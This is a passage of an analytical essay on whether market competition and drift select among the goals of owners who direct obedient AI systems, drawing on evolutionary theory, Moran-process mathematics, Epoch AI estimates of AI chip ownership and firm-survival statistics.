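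A human owner is a good interactor, because her whole fortune depends on her decisions, but a poor replicator, because nothing copies her. Her children are her biological offspring, but her capital may go to an animal charity instead of to them.

Firms are also clearly interactors, since they sign contracts and go bankrupt as wholes. Their offspring are harder to classify, because a spin-off usually starts with some of the parent's people and machines, not only a description of how the parent works. The philosopher James Griesemer's term "reproducer" fits spin-offs better than "replicator" because it covers inheritance through the transfer of material.

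The text of a mandate, by contrast, can be copied any number of times without error, but it does nothing until somebody supplies money and somebody else carries out the instructions. Copying the deed of Bruno's trust doesn't copy the trust's assets, so if another donor adopts the deed, the telescope goal gains only what that donor puts in.

AI values are a strange candidate for the unit of selection as long as intent alignment holds, because the AI pursues the goals of whoever instructs it. If Dev uses a copy of Ana's AI, the copy looks after the wetland, as Dev wants. Copying the AI therefore spreads its obedience but not Ana's goal. An AI's own dispositions can matter only where it obeys imperfectly or its instructions leave something open. If Ana never said how much risk to take, a cautious model would leave her with a different fortune than one inclined to gamble.

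### Yudkowsky's argument about corporations

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, argued that competition among firms does not amount to evolution. He was answering the common claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. He objected that this claim does not specify how much pressure there is.

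He granted that firms compete, die and occasionally spin off new firms. But much of a firm's character comes from a few senior people, and a chief executive cannot be copied. If a firm's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection has at most four generations in which to build anything up, because earlier effects have been lost. DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. This accuracy allows a gene with a 3% advantage to spread over 768 generations, and a second gene that depends on it can then arise. Even if corporations copied themselves that accurately, they would have had at most about ten generations so far.

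Yudkowsky did accept that incompetent firms go bust, so the firms we see are more competent than they would otherwise be. He compared this to the survival of stars. Stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible, but a long-burning star does not pass its longevity on to other stars, so astronomers should not expect to find stars with complex internal machinery for burning longer. He also described the effect in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A complex feature of a firm may take hundreds of bits to specify. People supply nearly all of them by designing the feature, and whether the firm goes bankrupt adds a handful more.

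For the four original owners, this measure gives only about half a bit for the shift from equal shares to the shares they hold after thirty years. (The figure is the average, weighted by final shares, of the base-2 logarithm of each owner's final share divided by the initial one.) If growth continued until Ana and Bruno held practically everything, the total would still be only one bit, which records whether an owner reinvests the whole return. That is far too little to design anything, though it is enough to make Dev lose every auction.

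So the argument is convincing for complex features, but it mostly doesn't apply to simple ones, such as a willingness to reinvest. The comparison with stars also omits growth. Ana's capital grows seventeenfold, while a star that outlasts its neighbours does not take up more of the sky.

The same essay considers the opposite case, in which copying is perfect. Suppose that tiny machines build copies of themselves from encrypted instructions, so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole text. Errors in assembly are then not heritable, because each new machine receives the original instructions, and without heritable variation there can be no selection. Yudkowsky allowed for a rare assembly fault that passes from machine to machine and shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. Even if each machine somehow needed only one atom, the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms would run out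 after about 166 doublings, in less than two days. By then the ratio of the faster type to the slower one would have risen by about one part in a million.

Selection likewise cannot act among identical copies of an AI model, however many there are, because they do not differ. New variation comes mostly when a developer trains a new version or an owner adjusts an old one. People choose those changes for a reason, so the changes are more like the designed features of Yudkowsky's firms than like random mutations.

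### Selection without reproduction

Yudkowsky's argument relies on counting generations, but a firm can keep its purpose and grow without having any. Whether natural selection can work without offspring is also an open question in research on the origin of life, because the early stages had no replicators, as Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave point out in *Selection without replicators*. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) tried to show by simulation that it can, in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*. They replace heredity, which relates parents to offspring, with "memory", which is the stability of the mix of types in a whole population. Memory can come from reproduction, but also from niche construction, in which organisms make lasting changes to their surroundings that help later organisms, as beavers do when they build dams.

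Their simulated world contains two types of unit, A and B, and neither can reproduce. The surroundings produce both at random, each at its own basic rate. Every unit of a niche-constructing type leaves a lasting mark that makes future units of its type more likely. At regular intervals an extinction wipes out every unit and leaves only the marks, so no unit can be the parent of a later one.

In the first simulations, B's basic production rate was twice A's, but A was better at niche construction and came to dominate in every version. When only A could construct niches and resources were unlimited, A made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. When B could also construct niches, half as well as A, and the two types shared a limited pool of resources, B was ahead at first and A took more than a dozen extinctions to reach a similar share.

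In the next simulations, both types had the same basic production rate, but A units lasted 10 time steps and B units lasted 20. Without niche construction, B dominated after each extinction, and the mix settled within about 20 steps. These lifetimes imply roughly two B units for each A, and nothing in this version pushes the ratio further. When only A could construct its niche, A took over despite its shorter life. When both could, and A was twice as good at it, they ended up about equal. Doubling A's ability again put A ahead before the first extinction.

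In a final set, Papale and colleagues linked 100 small environments in a grid. At the start, only one environment produced A. At each extinction, every unit had a 1% chance of moving to a neighbouring environment instead of disappearing. B still lasted twice as long but could not construct its niche. A dominated the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost replaced B after 35.

The paper presents these results as a proof of concept, and the rules of the model guarantee part of them, since A units can be expected to become more common if they leave marks that cause more A units. The simulations also give an idea of how large a disadvantage in production or durability the marks can outweigh. A sceptic could also call the marks a kind of inheritance that passes through the surroundings. The paper names corporations and social institutions as populations that might evolve in this way, but it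 doesn't model them.

In the version without niche construction, durability alone shifts the mix of owners to a new ratio, where it stays. If wetland trusts last twice as long as telescope trusts, and people found both at the same rate, there will eventually be two wetland trusts for every telescope trust, and the ratio will stay there. Compounding growth, by contrast, keeps changing the mix until one type holds nearly everything.

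Niche construction also gives Dev a chance he lacked before. Suppose he spends part of his return on school trips to the wetland, and all four owners then die and leave their money to people who grew up nearby. His goal could be the most common one among the new owners, even though his capital grew the slowest and he has no heir who takes after him in particular.

### Sorting and cumulative adaptation

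These simulations start with two types and have no mutation, so no new type can appear and selection can change only how common each type is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two examples to distinguish this kind of selection from the kind that produces new traits. Dark peppered moths became more common when industry changed their surroundings, but they had existed before. Darwin's finches evolved beaks outside the range of variation among their ancestors, as many rounds of selection adapted the beaks to particular seeds.

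Selection can sort existing goals, as with the moths, if the goals simply last while their holders grow at different rates. It needs repeated copying to build something new, as with the beaks. Suppose a company charter has twenty clauses, each with two possible versions, and one of the 1,048,576 combinations works far better than the rest. If a thousand firms have random charters, there is only about a one in a thousand chance that any of them has the best combination, and sorting can promote only charters that already exist. But if new firms copy the most successful charters with small changes, they can acquire the missing clauses one at a time.

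That works only if two of Godfrey-Smith's conditions hold. Each correct clause has to help a little by itself (smoothness), and copying has to preserve the clauses already in place. If each clause has a 90% chance of surviving a copy, all twenty survive only 12% of the time, compared with 98% if each clause has a 99.9% chance.

The hypothesis about owners' goals requires only sorting, because someone like Ana already exists and her share can grow without anything evolving. Cumulative adaptation would matter for a stranger possibility, in which institutions gradually acquire elaborate means of growth that no one designed or wanted. If Yudkowsky is right, human firms have probably had too few generations for that. A competent lawyer or an AI could also write the twenty clauses in an afternoon, without any cumulative adaptation.

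### Can an institution be a principal?

An institution might also replace the owner as the AI's principal. Kulveit argued for this in an exchange with Davidson about Davidson's notes on gradual disempowerment. He expects the AI systems of states and large companies to serve the interests of the institution rather than those of the people nominally in charge. He thinks even today's leaders are often closer to servants of their institution than to its masters. His example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which he traced through its predecessors to the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what it collected and could spend the money, but the king's role is now nominal.

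Kulveit then posed a dilemma about government AI. If the systems serve the state as a whole, officials will end up approving decisions they don't really make. If the systems serve a particular person, such as the US president, the country moves from a republic towards a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

Davidson asked what would make the AI systems favour the state over its leaders so strongly that the leaders lost power, and why the leaders would not notice and change the AI's goals. He added that an AI aligned with the state should presumably pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. The history of the English crown gives him some support, because kings noticed that they were losing control of taxation. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament, lost, and was executed in 1649.

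Their disagreement depends partly on whose instructions people decide the systems should treat as final. Human staff give an institution a character of its own because they keep their habits when a new director arrives. If perfectly obedient AI replaced them and took orders from the director, the director could change the whole institution overnight, and Davidson's picture would fit better than it does today. If the same AI took its orders from a charter that no single person could amend, the director would matter even less than now. The institution would then be a principal in the full sense, and competition could act on its purpose regardless of who was director.

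### A test for the unit

We can decide between the candidates in a given case by asking whose trait predicts growth when the others' traits are held fixed, and whose trait carries over to what comes next. An entity that meets the first test is an interactor. One that meets the second supplies the continuity that selection needs, whether by copying or by persisting.

Biologists answer the question about growth with a method called contextual analysis, which Heisler and Damuth proposed in 1987 as a way to settle arguments about group selection with data. It predicts each individual's fitness from its own trait and the trait of its group at the same time. For owners, the equation could be

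growth = a + b₁ × (owner's trait) + b₂ × (charter's trait) + b₃ × (AI's trait) + remainder

Each b is a selection gradient like those Holm and colleagues used for several traits of one firm, but here the traits belong to different entities. Critics have called the idea of an interactor too vague to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the statistical methods behind it are precise, and that researchers have used them in laboratory, field and breeding experiments to show strong effects of selection between groups.

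In this invented example, half of 100 equal-sized firms have patient owners, and the other half have strict charters that force them to reinvest. The numbers are growth factors over one period.

| | Strict charter | Loose charter |
|---|---|---|
| Patient owner | 40 firms, 1.30 | 10 firms, 1.10 |
| Impatient owner | 10 firms, 1.30 | 40 firms, 1.10 |

Among firms with the same type of charter, the owner makes no difference to growth. Firms with patient owners grow more on average, by a factor of 1.26 compared with 1.14 for the others, because they tend to have the type of charter that produces faster growth.

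All 100 firms then change hands, and the new owners' patience is unrelated to the old owners'. If the charters stay in force, firms with strict charters hold 54% of all capital after the first period and 58% after the second, so the charter passes both parts of the test. If the new owners rewrite the charters to suit themselves, the share of capital under strict charters falls back to about half. In that case the charter still predicts growth, but it does not persist through the change of owners.

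The test works only if the candidates vary independently. If every patient owner had a strict charter and every impatient owner a loose one, no amount of data could separate the effect of patience from the effect of the charter. If all 100 firms ran the same AI model, b₃ would be impossible to estimate. An AI's own values would pass the test only if firms with similar owners and charters grew at different rates under different models, and if successor models kept the difference.

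## Selection and chance when owners are few

In the example of the 100 firms, every firm with a strict charter grew by the same factor. Real fortunes also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to anyone's goals, such as a fire, a lawsuit or a lucky purchase of land. This luck mostly averages out among thousands of owners, but among five or ten it can make a goal dominant or wipe it out, whether or not the goal helps growth. Biologists call this effect drift and have worked out how strong selection has to be to overcome it.

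### Drift in the Moran process

The statistician Patrick Moran proposed a simple model of drift in 1958. Adapted to owners, it could describe an island with ten estates of equal size. At each step, one estate picked at random loses its owner, and the newcomer adopts the goal of one of the ten owners on the island at the time. At first, nine owners want a quiet life and one, Hana, wants growth. No new goals arrive, so eventually all ten owners will want the same thing. If newcomers have no preference, each original owner is equally likely to be the source of that shared goal, so Hana's chance is 10%.

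Now suppose that newcomers are r times as likely to copy an owner who wants growth as one who doesn't. At each step, the number of growth-seekers rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. It rises when a newcomer copies a growth-seeker and replaces an owner who isn't one, and falls when the reverse happens. A fall is therefore 1/r times as likely as a rise, however many growth-seekers there are.

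It follows that each additional growth-seeker adds less to the chance of a takeover than the one before. If the first adds x, the second adds x/r, the third x/r², and so on. With all N owners on board, the takeover is certain, so these additions must sum to 1. Solving for x gives the chance that a single growth-seeker's goal takes over:

x = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N)

The table shows this chance for a 10% advantage (r = 1.1), for no advantage, and for a 10% advantage held by the other owners.

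| Owners | 10% advantage | No advantage | Others have the 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.8% | 10% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 1% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.1% | practically zero |

Hana is more likely to take over among ten owners than among a thousand, but mainly because she starts with a tenth of the island. Compared with luck alone, her advantage makes a takeover only about 1.5 times as likely among ten owners, but 91 times as likely among a thousand. A goal that puts its owner at a disadvantage has a reasonable chance of taking over a population of ten and no realistic chance in a population of a thousand.

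The comparison is fairer if each goal starts with half of the owners. The favoured goal then wins 62% of the time among ten owners and more than 99% of the time among a hundred. As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs any advantage much smaller than 1/N, so with ten owners a 10% advantage is about the smallest that matters.

The rule also depends on how much the number of successors varies by chance. In his essay on corporations on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky put the chance that a beneficial mutation takes over a large population at roughly twice its advantage, or 6% for an advantage of 3%. In the Moran process the chance is only 2.9%, because some individuals happen to survive for many steps and leave many copies while others leave none. This doubles the variance in the number of copies compared with the usual model behind the 6%. If a few owners inspire hundreds of imitators and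 most inspire nobody, selection on goals would be weaker still.

### Fortunes that grow at uncertain rates

In the Moran process, somebody loses an estate at every step. But Ana and Carla, two of the four original owners, could each keep their fortunes for life, with no successors. Their shares would then change only because their fortunes grow at different rates, which depend partly on luck.

It is easiest to follow the logarithm of each fortune, because yearly growth then adds up instead of multiplying. Suppose that one owner's log wealth grows faster than another's by an average of d a year. Each owner's growth also varies from year to year with a standard deviation of s (the volatility), and the two owners' shocks have a correlation of c. If c is 0, their luck is unrelated, and if c is 1, they always have the same luck. After t years,

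expected gap = d × t

standard deviation of the gap = s × √(2(1 − c)t)

The expected gap grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with its square root. They are equal after

t = 2s²(1 − c)/d² years

By then, the owner with faster average growth has about an 84% chance of being ahead. That chance reaches 98% after four times as long.

| Difference in growth (d) | Volatility (s) | Correlation (c) | Years until the gap equals the noise | Chance of being ahead after 30 years |
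|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0 | 200 | 65% |
| 2% | 20% | 0.9 | 20 | 89% |
| 10% | 20% | 0 | 8 | 97% |

The original example with Ana, Carla and Dev did not include luck. If their average log growth stays the same but each fortune has an independent volatility of 20%, the gap between Ana and Dev equals the noise after about 9 years, and the gap between Ana and Carla does after about 37. Dev's wetland is expensive enough for its effect to show up within one lifetime, but the effect of a goal that costs its owner 2% a year probably would not.

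Luck also produces differences that look like selection. If ten owners start with equal wealth and have the same average growth and independent volatility of 20%, the richest will typically have about 29 times as much as the poorest after thirty years. If one of them instead grows 2% a year faster than the rest, that owner has a 21% chance of being the richest by then, compared with 10% if all ten had the same average growth. The richest owner will therefore usually be one of the other nine, who got ahead by luck.

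The difference d refers to average growth in log wealth, which can differ a lot from the average return. A yearly bet that gains 50% or loses 40% with equal odds has an average return of +5%, but one good year and one bad year turn 100 into 90. An owner who cares only about expected wealth would stake everything on this bet every year and would almost certainly end up poor. The combined wealth of a thousand owners who took it independently could still grow by about 5% a year for some decades, because a few of them would become enormously rich. So competition might favour the goal of maximising expected wealth when many owners hold it, but eliminate it when only one does.

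### What shared AI models could do to the noise

Raising c from 0 to 0.9 shortens the wait from 200 years to 20, because shocks that hit all owners equally leave their shares unchanged. In a biological version of this from Yudkowsky's essay, a "Frodo" gene saves its whole species from extinction but doesn't become more common, because those without it benefit equally.

Owners who run the same AI model would probably have more correlated luck. If the model overestimates the demand for office space, they all lose money on offices in the same year. A fault in a widely used chip could have a similar effect by slowing everybody down. Correlated luck would leave less noise to hide differences caused by goals. Selection among goals might therefore be more precise if everyone relies on the same few models than if every owner has a different, fallible human manager.

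However, a shared adviser could also reduce d. If the model persuades Carla to save like Ana until her children are grown, the difference in growth disappears during that period, even though their goals still differ. The time is inversely proportional to the square of d, so a fall in d from 2% to about 0.6% cancels the entire effect of raising c from 0 to 0.9.

Copies of one model could make the correlation negative if their owners mainly trade with each other, because one owner's gain is then another's loss. With c at −0.5, the wait for a 2% difference is 300 years. It is therefore hard to say whether shared models would strengthen selection overall. That depends on whether they equalise the owners' luck more than the owners' behaviour, and a study would have to measure both.

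### The effective number of owners

The effective number of owners is a better measure than a simple count, since a thousand small investors hardly matter if one person has 99% of the capital. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, and it equals the actual number of owners when all shares are equal. For three owners with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum of squares is 0.38 and the effective number is about 2.6. The sum of squares is also the chance that two dollars picked at random belong to the same person.

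For the four original owners, the effective number starts at 4 and falls to about 2.6 after thirty years, because Ana and Bruno have outgrown the others. By lowering the effective number, selection makes later selection less reliable. Luck also lowers it. With a volatility of 20%, the effective number for a hundred owners who start with equal fortunes and have identical average growth would fall to perhaps a third of its initial value after thirty years.

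The effective number affects how soon a difference between goals becomes visible. Suppose half of the capital belongs to owners who grow 2% a year faster than the rest, all with independent volatility of 20%. With two equal owners, the gap takes 200 years to equal the noise, as before. With eight it takes about 50 years, and with a hundred only about four, because the average over fifty fortunes fluctuates much less than any one of them. In general, the time is inversely proportional to the effective number, provided that an owner's goal has nothing to do with the size of the fortune. (Biologists also speak of an "effective population size", but they define it by the strength of drift in reproduction, so the two numbers can differ.)

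### Who owns AI computing capacity

No register lists the owners of all AI systems and what they want, but there are fairly good estimates of who owns the chips that AI runs on. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, converts every chip into equivalents of one widely used model, Nvidia's H100, by comparing their peak operations per second. By this measure, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

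Epoch AI also found that the combined share of the five largest owners, all American, rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The table uses rounded figures and a world total of 20 million.

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 0.063 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 0.031 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 0.016 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 0.013 |
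| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 0.003 |
| Everyone else | 5.7 | 28.5% | between 0 and 0.014 |

The last row is a range because nobody has a complete list of the smaller owners. They add almost nothing to the sum of squares if they are all tiny, and about 0.014 if each is nearly as large as Oracle, so the effective number of owners is between 7.2 and 8.0. Within that range, a 10% advantage in the Moran process would give results little better than chance.

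The number of owners depends on how ownership is defined. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to owners without strict legal criteria. Technology companies own some data centres jointly with outside investors, and the chips in others are collateral for loans. The table counts capacity that an AI developer rents as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very few of the chips they use, hardly appear in it.

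The companies that decide what the chips do may matter more for the spread of goals than those that own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Among these five alone, the effective number is 4.5. The estimates are very uncertain (DeepMind's ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but moderate errors would not change the effective number much.

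The owners' fortunes are also linked. Anthropic rents most of its capacity from Google and Amazon, so when it grows, some of the money goes to the owner of a rival laboratory. It has also agreed to rent a large data centre from SpaceX, which owns another rival. These contracts spread one company's success among several owners, which probably raises c, the correlation between their fortunes.

The five developers together used less than half of the world's AI capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest runs other systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media. In the article's simple projection, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. If they shared that equally and every other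 user had a tiny share, the effective number of users would fall to about 3.

Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* ("By 2028, most of the world's AI computing power will belong to just two companies") reports a similar forecast by Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. He expects these two companies to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Each new generation of chips performs three to five times as much computation per watt, so their half of the new capacity would provide more computing power than everything installed earlier.

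Some evidence suggests that concentration is not increasing steadily. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that in the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to customers outside the five largest grew faster than its sales to those five. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI capacity, so concentration could increase more slowly if this sales pattern continues.

Even an exact count of companies would not settle the number of principals. There could be more principals than companies if each company's many shareholders have a real say, or fewer if the same investors hold shares in all the companies. If the US government could direct all five of the largest owners, the effective number of goals guiding the use of their chips might be close to one.

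### When no owner wants maximum growth

A small population of owners may not contain the goal that competition would favour. Suppose that 5% of potential owners want growth above all else. If eight owners are a random sample of all potential owners, there is a 66% chance that none of the eight has this goal. With a hundred owners, the chance is about 0.6%.

Owners are unlikely to be a random sample. People who care a lot about growth are more likely to start large companies, so half or more of the eight might be growth-seekers. If all of them are, selection again has no differences in goals to act on, as in the opening example, where all the owners wanted wetlands.

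In the long run, the range of owners' goals matters more than their variance. On average, eight equal owners have seven eighths of the variance of the population they come from, so selection can start at almost full strength. But it can't raise the average beyond the most extreme owner. If reinvestment rates follow a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest rate is typically around 64% among eight owners and 82% among a thousand. Once the owner with the highest rate among the eight owns nearly everything, the average stays near 64% until a new owner arrives or an existing one changes their mind.

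In the Moran process, such arrivals make population size matter even more. Suppose every owner has the same small chance of switching to a new goal. A larger population produces more switches, but each new goal with no advantage has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over. The two effects cancel exactly, so these goals take over equally often in populations of any size. Among ten owners, goals with a 10% advantage take over about 1.5 times as often as goals with no advantage, and among a thousand owners they do so 91 times as often. Each goal with the 10% advantage is less likely to take over a thousand owners than ten (9.1% against 14.8%), but a hundred times as many appear among the thousand, so takeovers are far more frequent there.

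Companies enter the market for AI chips and change direction within it. Oracle spent about $7 billion on all its equipment and buildings in 2023 and about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, which made it one of the five largest owners. SpaceX built data centres for its own AI and now rents some of that capacity to competitors. Both companies changed strategy, but whether anyone's ultimate goal changed is unknown. These examples suggest that the list of the largest owners can change within a few years, much sooner than a 2% difference in growth could change it.

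When there are so few owners, whoever decides who may join them has a lot of influence over the mix of goals. A bank that finances only fast-growing AI companies, or a regulator that licenses only cautious ones, could determine that mix before competition has any effect. If entrants are chosen for their goals, the mix reflects the preferences of the bank or regulator, and the growth rates of existing owners explain little of it.

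### Long horizons and fast growth

Over a long enough period, even a small difference in growth rates outweighs luck, because the expected gap grows faster than the noise. If two owners' growth rates differ by 0.1% a year and each has independent volatility of 20%, the expected gap equals the noise after 80,000 years. If owners or their foundations last that long, luck delays selection but doesn't prevent it.

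The mathematics is right, but it assumes that no owner ever drops out. On Hana's island, extra time doesn't help her once the last growth-seeker has lost an estate. The chance of a takeover is still 14.8% after a million steps, because one goal or the other has taken over long before then. Real owners are somewhere between the two models, since companies go bankrupt and rivals buy them. The reply also holds only if the same goal favours growth throughout. If thrift favours growth in one century and daring does in the next, the difference d changes sign, and the gap can shrink again.

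The case for selection is stronger when growth is fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022. When everyone's capital grows at 10% a year, a goal that reduces its owner's log growth by a tenth produces a d of just under 1%, and the gap takes about 880 years to equal the noise. At 3.3-fold growth, the same goal produces a d of about 12%, and the gap takes under six years. Volatility would surely be higher in such an industry, but even at 50% the gap would take about 35 years, still far less than 880.

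Not all fast growth has this effect. If a technology triples every owner's resources but leaves the differences between their log growth rates unchanged, shares change no faster. If it speeds up the whole economy tenfold, so that ten years of both growth and luck fit into one, the wait becomes a tenth as long. But if the differences in growth rates and the shocks in a typical year both become ten times as large, the wait stays the same.

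Growth this fast also cannot last long, because thirty-five years of it would multiply capacity by more than a billion billion. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the existing supply, they can keep quadrupling their capacity only if the economy changes dramatically.

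The limit on growth also limits selection, because the effect of selection depends on total growth. Suppose that the owner who gives up a tenth of log growth starts level with one who gives up nothing, and that luck plays no part. When the faster fortune has grown a thousandfold, the slower one is half its size. When the faster fortune has grown a millionfold, the slower one is a quarter of its size. The slower owner has lost serious influence but is far from eliminated, and the loss stops growing when expansion stops.

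Yudkowsky argued from his example of self-copying machines that scarcity alone doesn't keep selection going, because a substantial part of the population has to die repeatedly to free up resources. If eight owners and their obedient AIs divided everything among themselves and never lost any of it, their shares would stay as they were when growth ended.

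## Company records on survival and market selection

Stock exchanges, tax offices and statistical agencies record when firms appear, how fast they grow and when they disappear, often for thousands of firms. Economists have used these records to test the old claim that markets eliminate firms that fail to pursue profit. If markets do this thoroughly, expensive goals could die out among company owners within a few decades, much faster than through the compounding in the earlier examples.

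### Alchian's argument and Penrose's objection

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets can favour profitable behaviour even if nobody knows how to maximise profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still driving. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict this without knowing the travellers' reasons. Firms likewise need profit to survive. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection.

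He deliberately wrote "positive" profits, not "maximum" profits. A firm only has to cover its costs in competition with the firms that exist, which may all be mediocre. *Theories of market selection* (Fontanelli, 2023) traces a stronger version of the argument to Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that only rational firms survive, so economists can safely ignore the others.

Dev passes Alchian's test every year because he never runs at a loss, even though he spends his whole return on the wetland. He can pass even Friedman's version if his firm earns as much as it can and he spends the profit elsewhere. Competition can bankrupt a firm when its owner's goal interferes with how it earns money, but not because of how the owner spends the profit afterwards. That spending does still affect how fast the firm can grow.

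Edith Penrose replied in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) that Alchian had removed motives from his explanation but still relied on them. Animals compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can feed. Firms have no such urge to multiply. New firms enter a market because people want the profits to be made there, and without that desire, existing firms would face no pressure to be efficient. She also noted that firms try to change their surroundings as well as adapt to them, for instance by advertising or lobbying.

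Her objection implies that the strength of selection among owners' goals depends on the mix of goals. If Ana is in the same business as Carla and Dev, her expansion pushes down their prices and makes their goals harder to afford. If Ana retires and nobody like her takes her place, that pressure eases.

### How long listed companies last

In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied 26,561 publicly traded companies, most of them North American, from 1950 to 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales to the database and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

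Many of the companies were still alive in 2009, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out gives a half-life of 7 years, but excludes the longest-lived companies. A better method divides the number of deaths by the total number of years all the companies survived. A company still reporting sales after thirty years adds thirty years to the total and no death. This method gives 0.058 deaths per company per year and a half-life of about 12 years, if the risk of death is the same at every age.

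The Kaplan–Meier method does not need that assumption. It takes the companies that reached each age, finds the fraction that survived the following year, and multiplies these fractions. If 95% of companies survive their first year and 90% of those survive their second, 85.5% survive both. A curve fitted to the results gives a half-life of about 10.5 years. Few companies in the database died before 1975, which suggests that its compilers missed some early failures. However, the estimates for 1975 to 2009 alone differ by less than two years.

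The risk of death among these companies was also nearly constant with age. Deaths were somewhat rarer in the first few years, perhaps because a newly listed company has plenty of cash, but after that age made little difference. With a half-life of ten years, about 500 of 1,000 newly listed companies remain after ten years, 250 after twenty and 125 after thirty. Researchers had variously argued that young firms are more fragile, that they are protected while their starting capital lasts, and that old firms grow rigid.

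Daepp and colleagues extrapolated the pattern far beyond their data. They calculated that, at a death rate of 0.1 a year, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. They noted that this conflicts with the existence of Japanese and European firms that have lasted for centuries. But a rate of 0.1 corresponds to a half-life of 7 years, an estimate that omits the longest-lived companies. With a half-life of ten years, about 95 of the 100 million would reach 200. Small differences in the death rate can therefore determine whether any firm survives long enough to carry a purpose across centuries.

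### Why frequent exits are weak evidence of selection

A death rate this high does not by itself show selection on owners' goals. Competition selects against a goal only if firms with that goal die more often, or grow more slowly, than the rest. Suppose half of the 1,000 companies have patient owners, and every company faces the same risk of dying. After thirty years only 125 companies are left, and about half of them still have patient owners.

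The constant risk is some evidence against strong selection on survival. If some companies were more durable than others, the fragile ones would die early and the average risk among the survivors would fall. For example, if half the companies had a 2% risk of dying each year and the other half had a 12% risk, the overall death rate would start at 7% and drop to about 3% after twenty years. Daepp and colleagues found no such decline, although companies that start out larger do tend to live longer. Perhaps lasting differences in durability are small, or perhaps the durable companies become more fragile as they age, which cancels the effect.

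Few of these deaths are recorded as failures either. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of them, bankruptcy 4.5% and liquidation 3.5%. Another 28% fall under "other" and 15% under "unlisted". If those proportions hold throughout, about 395 of the 875 companies that disappear within thirty years merge or are acquired, and about 70 go bankrupt or into liquidation.

An acquisition can replace a company's goals, but shareholders who sell for cash keep their own, as Carla did when she sold to Ana. These records therefore show when listed companies disappear, but the resources that matter for the hypothesis belong to people, who can hold shares in one company after another.

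### Splitting productivity growth into parts

Exit is only one way for resources to move between firms. A more informative method compares all the firms in an economy at two dates and splits the growth of average productivity into parts. In an invented town, for example, four bakeries employ the same total number of workers at both dates.

| Bakery | Share of workers before | Share after | Loaves per worker before | Loaves per worker after |
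|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | 50% | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| Station | 30% | 30% | 60 | 70 |
| Harbour | 20% | closed | 40 | – |
| Corner | not yet open | 10% | – | 80 |

Average output rises from 76 loaves per worker to 89, a gain of 13. The Mill bakery bakes 24 more loaves per worker than the old average, and its share of workers grows by ten percentage points, so reallocation contributes 2.4. The Station bakery has 30% of the workers and improves by 10 loaves per worker, which contributes 3. The Harbour bakery had 20% of the workers and baked 36 fewer loaves per worker than the old average, so its closure contributes 7.2. The Corner bakery opens with 10% of the workers and bakes 4 more loaves per worker than the old average, which contributes 0.4.

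Reallocation between surviving firms belongs to the selection term of the Price equation, and change within firms belongs to the transmission term. Exit is also selection, because a firm that closes has a growth factor of zero. Its share falls from q to 0, so the calculation used for surviving firms also gives its contribution exactly. Only entry has no counterpart in the original equation.

Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, applied this method to Danish firms with at least eight full-time-equivalent workers. He measured productivity as value added per worker and weighted each firm by its share of employment. He also applied the Price equation within itself to separate selection between industries from selection between firms within an industry. The figures are percentage points of total growth.

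| | 1992–1999 | 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection between industries | −0.76 | 3.34 |
| Selection between firms in an industry | 2.19 | 4.86 |
| Change within firms | −0.22 | 6.89 |
| Entry | 1.18 | 6.28 |
| Exit | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Total productivity growth | 3.42 | 22.61 |

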